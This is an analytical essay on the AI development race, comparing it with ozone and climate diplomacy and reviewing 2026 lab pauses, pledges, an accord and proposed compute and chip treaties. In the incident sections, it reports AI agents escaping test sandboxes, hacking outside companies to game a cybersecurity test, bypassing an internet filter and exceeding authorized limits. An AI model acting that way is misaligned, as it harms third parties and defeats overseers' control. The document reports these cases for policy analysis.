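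The first part of the formula resembles pollution. It is the diffuse part of the problem, and it grows with the number of actors. Each of three labs counts only a third of the risk it adds, so it demands three times as large a reduction before it will wait. The AI industry has few labs, so this matters much less than the prize. With a hundred labs, far more than the five at which Gan's calculations stop, the first part would come to 25 percent and the second to about 22 percent.

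| Three labs in Gan's scenario | Time to reach AI that surpasses human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for every lab | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four. These numbers are based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real risk. He inferred the size of the prize rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, found that the shared risk and the losses from waiting could not fully explain that share, and attributed the rest to the prize.

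The division between the two causes is uncertain even within the model. The prize accounts for about 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes the shared-risk problem first, because each cause makes the other worse. The model still supports the more modest conclusion that making AI companies liable for all the harm they cause would leave part of the race in place, since they would still want to win.

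Two other lines of research leave out the shared disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a repeated race in which only the teams that took risks lose their benefits in a disaster. The same is true in the experiment with human players reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players made more unsafe choices when they were behind, which supports the worry about laggards, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. People who are reckless when only they bear the risk may be even more reckless when it falls on others, but this experiment could not test that.

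Competition can also improve safety when failures hurt customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on an AI system and will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the system's provider to invest more in safety. This could reduce errors that embarrass a bank or a hospital, but it offers little protection against harms to people who are not customers.

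### Many small transfers of control

Some harms from AI are diffuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, because those harms fall on other people. For instance, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers and the developer loses little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "systemic risks" to mean threats that emerge as AI spreads through society and that no single actor intended.

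The catastrophic version is "gradual disempowerment". *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. A firm replaces some staff with AI because it is cheaper, then lets AI make purchasing and hiring decisions because it is faster. Competitors have to follow or lose customers. Governments do the same with administration and defence. Each step reduces people's influence only slightly, but after enough steps institutions no longer need human workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and have less reason to serve people.

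This loss of human influence has the structure of a Type-2b vulnerability. A company that kept people in charge would bear the full cost of doing so and make no measurable difference to humanity's influence. The loss could happen without reckless developers or even badly behaved AI, so an agreement among the leading labs to test their systems more carefully would not prevent it.

It is harder to say whether the result would be devastation, which Bostrom defines in terms of deaths and lost GDP. If AI systems ran the world efficiently, GDP could rise for decades while people lost control of the world. Anyone who applies Bostrom's term to that outcome has to either judge how bad the loss of control is in itself or expect it to lead to mass deaths or poverty later.

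Matthew Barnett disputes that humans losing power to AI would be bad. Commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a summary posted by Kulveit (2025), he pointed out that the industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's power and that few people now regret this. He thinks a peaceful decline could likewise be good from an impartial point of view. But aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed food and laws much as they did. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI systems that gain power matter morally themselves or continue to look after humans.

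Other critics think people could keep their influence by owning shares in the AI economy or by taxing it. Defenders reply that ownership and taxes protect people only as long as governments enforce them, and that those governments would depend less and less on their citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, partly agrees, saying that cultures have so far had to keep humans productive to survive and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete.

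Some critics also expect well-behaved AI advisers to warn people in time. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to common objections, argues that researchers too readily leave the problem to future AI. The climate record partly supports this, since governments have had good warnings for decades and emissions are still growing. Advice can reveal a collective-action problem, but somebody still has to pay for acting on it. But gradual disempowerment is still an argument about incentives, whereas ozone loss and warming were measurable before governments agreed to much. The argument also depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything, which may not happen.

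### Comparing the payoffs

The table compares the race to build very powerful AI with the two environmental problems.

| | Ozone | Climate | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decision-makers | A few chemical firms and their governments | Large emitters, and everyone who uses fossil fuels | A handful of developers and their governments |
| Gain from getting ahead | A larger share of the market for substitutes | Little, since cheap fuel is useful to leaders and laggards alike | Market leadership and possibly military supremacy |
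| Who bears the harm | Everyone, but especially people with light skin | Everyone, but especially poor countries | Everyone, including the developer, if people lose control of AI |
| Warning signs | Measurable loss of ozone | Measurable warming | Failures and capabilities that companies can hide |
| Time to react | Decades | Decades | Possibly a few years |
| Military value of the activity | Small | Armies need fuel but gain little by emitting more than a rival | Potentially very large |

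*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI is the harder problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what humans can.) The paper ranks each country's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Over the long run, a stable climate is worth 4 to every country, and a country that pollutes while others cut emissions gets only 3, because the damage eventually reaches it too. With AI, mutual restraint is worth 3, but a country that races while the other holds back gets 4. The temptation to race does not shrink with time, because a leader can use its AI to increase its lead. A rival also can't easily see how far ahead the leader is, and there may be no second round in which to punish it.

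The climate half of this argument is too optimistic. Visible damage has not yet made every country want to cut emissions, and it did not reliably have that effect in laboratory games either. The AI half is stronger, particularly on military value. A government that gives up CFCs does not have to worry that a neighbour will gain a military advantage by continuing to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival.

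Governments have managed to limit nuclear weapons even though these, like AI, have great military value. The essay argues that the conditions that helped them do so are missing for AI. A country that suffered a nuclear attack could strike back, which might be impossible against an enemy with superintelligence. Nuclear tests shake the ground and leave traces in the air, while AI development happens inside data centres. Governments also had decades to build nuclear treaties.

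But the essay itself raises the strongest counterargument to its case. The prize is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it has built, and racing makes this less likely. If both sides believe that the winner would probably lose control, racing while the other holds back is no longer attractive, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game. Some people also expect AI to be easier than climate because two or three front-runners can negotiate and watch one another in a way that billions of fuel users can't, and because each would lose everything in the disaster it risked. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that care only about profit will hold back if the danger is high enough.

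The small number of developers makes agreement easier, as it did with CFC producers, but the shared danger may help less. The danger restrains only people who believe in it, and the companies and governments most willing to race are likely to be those that doubt it. As with the ozone treaty, agreement would be easier if each major participant expected to gain from restraint. The United States had estimates showing that the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs even if it acted alone, but nobody has comparably persuasive estimates for slowing AI.

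Roussel and colleagues cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who challenge the assumption that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, restraint is easier than most of the models imply, although developers could still race if they believed in that advantage. A commercial race is also hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. The International AI Safety Report notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, but firms in every industry face deadlines. Several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these work over time.

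Others think the danger is too small to justify slowing down. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more, depending on the question. About half or more put it lower. If the danger is very small, fast development may be good for the public, and an agreement to slow down would resemble a cartel. Critics of the 2026 proposals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

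A 5 percent chance of extinction would still be enormous by the standards of any other industry, so doubts about the higher estimates aren't enough to dismiss the risk. Whether delay would make AI safer also matters. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because safety researchers use the extra time to learn. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a rule that bound every lab would not slow the labs down.

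## How AI companies and governments tried to slow the race in 2026

No government made the leading AI labs slow down in 2026. Most of the restraint came from the companies themselves, often after their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Outsiders could check very few of the companies' promises, some of which depended on what rivals did.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In early 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, weakened its public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this commitment, which the company first made in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of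 more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one stopped to add safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. DuPont had made a similar argument against an ozone treaty with few members.

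The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. An appendix describes three situations in which the company's behaviour depends on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
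| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The exact condition in the first row is that Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

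None of the three situations covers a close race against a careless rival, which is especially dangerous in the racing models. In Gan's model, a lab acting alone needs a much larger cut in risk to justify a delay than it would under a rule for every lab, which is why a company would avoid promising to wait in that case. Anthropic is offering to cooperate if everyone else does, which is more than a free rider would offer. But it wants strong evidence about all its competitors first, and it judges that evidence itself.

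Outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic follows its policy. The company promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside review whenever it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model. Its board can change the policy at any time, so breaking a promise would mainly harm the company's reputation.

Anthropic lost trust in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company "to a mast". Anthropic did not restore the promise in response. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),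 in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### The break-ins and the staff letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

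A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The number of signatures later passed 1,290. The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026).

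The signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This was easy to do, because nobody who signed or endorsed the letter had to change anything. Still, it suggests that many people in the race would like a way out if they could be sure that others would take it too.

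The companies' own pauses went further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's own post, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

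Neither company made these pauses conditional on its rivals doing the same. But a company whose agents attack strangers has its own reasons to stop them, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. These pauses are therefore better evidence that labs respond to accidents than that they will accept falling behind rivals for the public's benefit.

In another incident at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then stopped all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company alone would decide when to restart.

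OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to its main model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was probably more expensive than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a product launch while its competitors continued with theirs. Again, a model that ignores its limits may also be a bad product. Anyone could see whether OpenAI released the model, but only the company knew how badly the model had done in the tests or how much it would have to improve.

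### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents, which had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

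Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he thought another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, though how much researchers would learn in that time is still uncertain.

He proposed three steps.

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
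2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. In the same essay, Amodei backed restricting exports of advanced chips to China so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

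Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, endorsed the essay too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public instead. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which escaped from a test inside the company.

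Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. If every company delays whenever its own model is unsafe, companies don't need to coordinate. This approach works for failures that would embarrass the developer, but not for risks that fall mostly on other people or that a company accepts because it fears losing the race.

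Donald Trump was blunter, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His opposition was a more serious obstacle than a rival's doubts because Amodei's second step needed government support.

Another objection concerns who would have the power to slow or stop AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also argued, in comments on Amodei's later proposals, that the largest labs would end up writing rules that kept others out. Hanson had raised a similar objection to Bostrom's world authority. The objection is fair, although a rule that applied only to the few most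 advanced labs would exempt most smaller companies.

### Letting the evaluators in

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

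The difficult point was what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

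Jacob Krell, a security specialist, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the commitment by Anthropic and OpenAI had "not entirely survived contact with reality". Both companies were letting evaluators in, but they could not offer the full access they had promised because they needed to protect trade secrets.

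The arrangement has nevertheless given outsiders information they would otherwise lack. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Any agreement on pace would need measurements like this. But METR needed Anthropic's invitation to make its estimate, whereas scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 without China's permission.

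If Anthropic threw METR out, everybody would soon know. Among the promises of 2026, this is probably the hardest to break quietly.

### An accord and a hotline

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, having an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hiring an outside auditor or evaluator, and putting an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems (Business Standard, *US AI accord*, 2026).

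The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but not on a common auditor or a method of testing. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its word. None of the four layers would slow down a company that was satisfied with its own controls, which may be why Zuckerberg could praise the accord as "a significant positive step" two weeks after playing down the need for a slowdown. (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces his comment.)

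The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. For now, Anthropic's work with METR goes further than the accord requires.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to even less. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, according to Reuters' coverage of the summit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation but mentioned no limits on AI development.

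A hotline could still be useful. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers on its own, an early call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack. But neither side can verify that the other reports everything, and a government that kept quiet about an incident would face no set penalty.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic took its largest voluntary steps in the autumn, and Amodei described them in his second essay, published on 30 November. The company had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. It wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if its safety work was not ready.

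Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company said the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

The other new rule concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days, under a law that would also mandate risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

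The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at how short the fourteen-day delay was. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of models separate today's systems from dangerous ones, a delay of fourteen days for each would add 84 days in total, while the rule Amodei wants from Congress would add between 360 and 540. Even these figures are too high, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

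METR's estimate also suggests that a company can slow down and still move much faster than it did when people first started to worry. If Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year ago, then even if all progress stopped for the six-week delay, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. In practice, some progress continues during the delay.

It is also hard to confirm that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. One partial check is that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public in November. Lying in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even this critic believes that Anthropic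 moved something.

### Did slowing down cost them anything?

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two labs is three months, six weeks is half of it. Tech Trenches also quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

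These estimates come from the head of a company that wants credit for its sacrifices. The prospectus is somewhat better evidence, because in it the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that the measures actually slowed the company.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major stock index had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the essay. The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay.

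Anthropic kept selling new products throughout. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the second. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) says that OpenAI also kept releasing its most advanced models, and that both companies said they aimed to moderate the pace rather than stop. Google, which had announced no comparable delay, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

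Google carried on releasing models while Anthropic waited, but those releases don't show that Google gained from the delay. Labs plan launches months ahead, and a model that starts training in January instead of November will come out late in 2027 or whenever the work is done. Any ground Anthropic lost by waiting would appear then. The evidence so far is compatible with Anthropic having lost a lot of ground or almost none.

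Some of the delay may also have been in Anthropic's own interest. Better protection for its model weights makes them harder for a competitor or a foreign government to steal, which helps Anthropic keep its lead. It is harder to explain by self-interest why Anthropic moved researchers from capabilities to safety work, which a commenter on StanislavKrym's post counts among the company's costly actions.

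### Whether the labs may legally agree to slow down

Each lab made these decisions separately. Amodei's second step would require them to act together, and he says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* (2026) reports that he wants governments to organize the discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

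His concern is reasonable. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that restrain trade, and competitors that agree to limit their output usually break it. A good motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. A court might treat a pact to delay new models the same way.

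Other forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Companies can usually agree on testing standards, as long as the standards are not a cover for limiting competition, and they can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the labs have not signed an agreement to slow down together, but not why each has done so little alone or why the White House accord contains no common method of testing.

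### Aerosol bans and voluntary pledges

The table compares the main steps by what each depended on, who could check it, and what a party would lose by breaking its commitment.

| Step | Conditional on rivals? | Could outsiders check it? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Yes, for the promised delays | Partly, through risk reports and some outside reviews | Reputation |
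| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | It asked for shared tools | Nothing to check | None |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model | No | The release, but not the tests | Reputation, and blame for another accident |
| Embedded evaluators | No for Anthropic; OpenAI followed | Yes, within limits the companies set | A visible dispute with the evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies signed together | By auditors each company chooses | Embarrassment |
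| US–China hotline | Needs both governments | Hardly | Loss of trust |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | Barely, apart from its prospectus | Reputation, and possible legal trouble over the prospectus |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Possibly by embedded evaluators | Reputation |

Anthropic's evaluator pledge and training delay most resemble the American aerosol ban of 1978, in that one party acted first and then urged others to follow. But the aerosol ban was a law that covered every manufacturer in the country, while Anthropic's delay covers only Anthropic, which can end it at any time. The manufacturers also had cheap alternatives to CFC sprays, whereas Anthropic has no cheap alternative to training a better model.

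The US government asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban only after putting the ban fully into effect at home. Anthropic, by contrast, wants Congress to impose a waiting period at least four times as long as the one the company has adopted. That is consistent with its view that a long delay makes sense only if everyone accepts it, but it gives rivals less proof that the company is serious.

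The accord is closer to pledge and review, and weaker than the Paris Agreement's version. Paris members have to report their emissions and submit the figures to outside experts, while the companies have no common measure of danger or progress to report. The public safety goals in Anthropic's scaling policy also work like pledges, since the company sets them and grades its own results.

Anthropic's conditional promises resemble the Montreal Protocol's ratification threshold in that both protect a party from having to act alone. But governments could count ratifications, whereas Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether every competitor was safe enough, and none of those competitors has promised anything in return.

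## Which parts of the Montreal Protocol could work for AI

The Montreal Protocol's rules suited the chemicals it controlled because governments could measure them, a few firms made them, and other products could replace them. Negotiators could write similar rules for AI, but whether those rules would work depends on how far AI shares these features.

One of the most detailed proposals comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop everyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, possibly for decades. They admit that neither government is willing to sign it now and call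 their numbers best guesses.

### Counting operations instead of kilograms

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* points out that rich and poor members alike accepted binding commitments with dates and measurable amounts. For AI, the usual candidate for a measurable amount is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

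Scher and colleagues propose these limits.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve the run in advance and can monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would have stopped developers from training some of the models they released in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep running the 50 to 100 existing models that exceeded the limit, but not train them much further.

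Other proposals would allow far larger models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, only four of which specify limits. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Any fixed limit would also weaken over time. A kilogram of CFC-11 does as much damage now as it did in 1987, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the 10²⁴ limit after one year. After a little over four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²², so its developer would not need approval. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind most current language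 models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of average progress.

The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, ways of spreading training across many sites, and better AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the same reason for such limits: if governments controlled only compute, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms.

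Scher and colleagues think inspectors could track the most important researchers, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them could develop a new approach on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The Montreal Protocol never had to restrict research, and its success depended on chemists being free to look for alternatives.

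Limits on training also do nothing about the dangers of existing models. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought the models of the time could do little to advance AI research. If Amodei is right that AI now helps build its successors, a treaty would also have to monitor what companies do with finished models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

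### Chips as a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions removed the competitive advantage of staying outside the treaty, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Scher and colleagues would apply a similar rule to AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders either chips or the machines that make them. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling the machines would require the consent of both the United States and China. A country that left the treaty could use its chips for only a few years before they became outdated, but it could use the machines to keep making new ones.

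The chip industry is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce those processors. Taiwan's disputed status need not be an obstacle to an agreement, because Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

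The threat to withhold chips would also be fairly credible. Members of an AI treaty would have a selfish reason to stop selling chips to countries that might build something dangerous, just as members of the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to stop buying CFCs from outsiders. But the AI treaty's members would give up more revenue than the Protocol's members did, and chip companies would probably lobby against the rule.

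Exclusion from the chip trade would be expensive for most countries, since they have no advanced chip industry. It would put less pressure on China, which has begun to make notable AI chips of its own. It would put hardly any on the United States, because Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off American companies, especially after the US government threatened countries that supported a carbon charge on shipping.

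China and the United States would therefore have to join for other reasons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Trade restrictions could help restrain those developers, but they could not bring about the agreement between China and the United States.

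The United States already restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, and Amodei supports restrictions on China even during a slowdown. These controls have a different purpose from the Montreal Protocol's import bans, which a country outside the treaty could escape by proving that it met the limits. Controls meant to keep a rival behind give it a strong reason to build its own chips but none to limit its training. They also weaken the threat of trade restrictions, because a country that already cannot buy the best chips has less to lose by staying outside a treaty. The US government could still offer to relax the controls in return for limits that it could verify.

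### Paying countries to hold back

Money and technical help made the ozone treaty more attractive to poor countries. The Multilateral Fund also paid for research and for sharing knowledge about replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, according to IDOS's *World Ozone Day*. Security agreements have offered similar help. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five security arrangements and found that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both help members use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes.

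An AI treaty could offer countries access to existing models and supervised data centres. This might be enough to persuade most governments to join, because few countries are close to building the most advanced AI and the others would give up little by promising not to build it. But members would have to be careful about what they shared, because teaching engineers to train a permitted model could help them train a banned one. This was less of a problem under the Montreal Protocol, because teaching manufacturers to make a new refrigerant did not help them make CFCs.

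Paying the leading countries for a delay would be much harder. The Multilateral Fund covered only the extra cost of replacing CFCs, which came to a few hundred million dollars in its first years. If advanced AI would raise annual American economic growth by one percentage point, a five-year delay would leave the economy about 5 percent smaller, a loss of well over a trillion dollars a year by the fifth year. No other country could afford to compensate the United States for that, and nobody could calculate the amount reliably.

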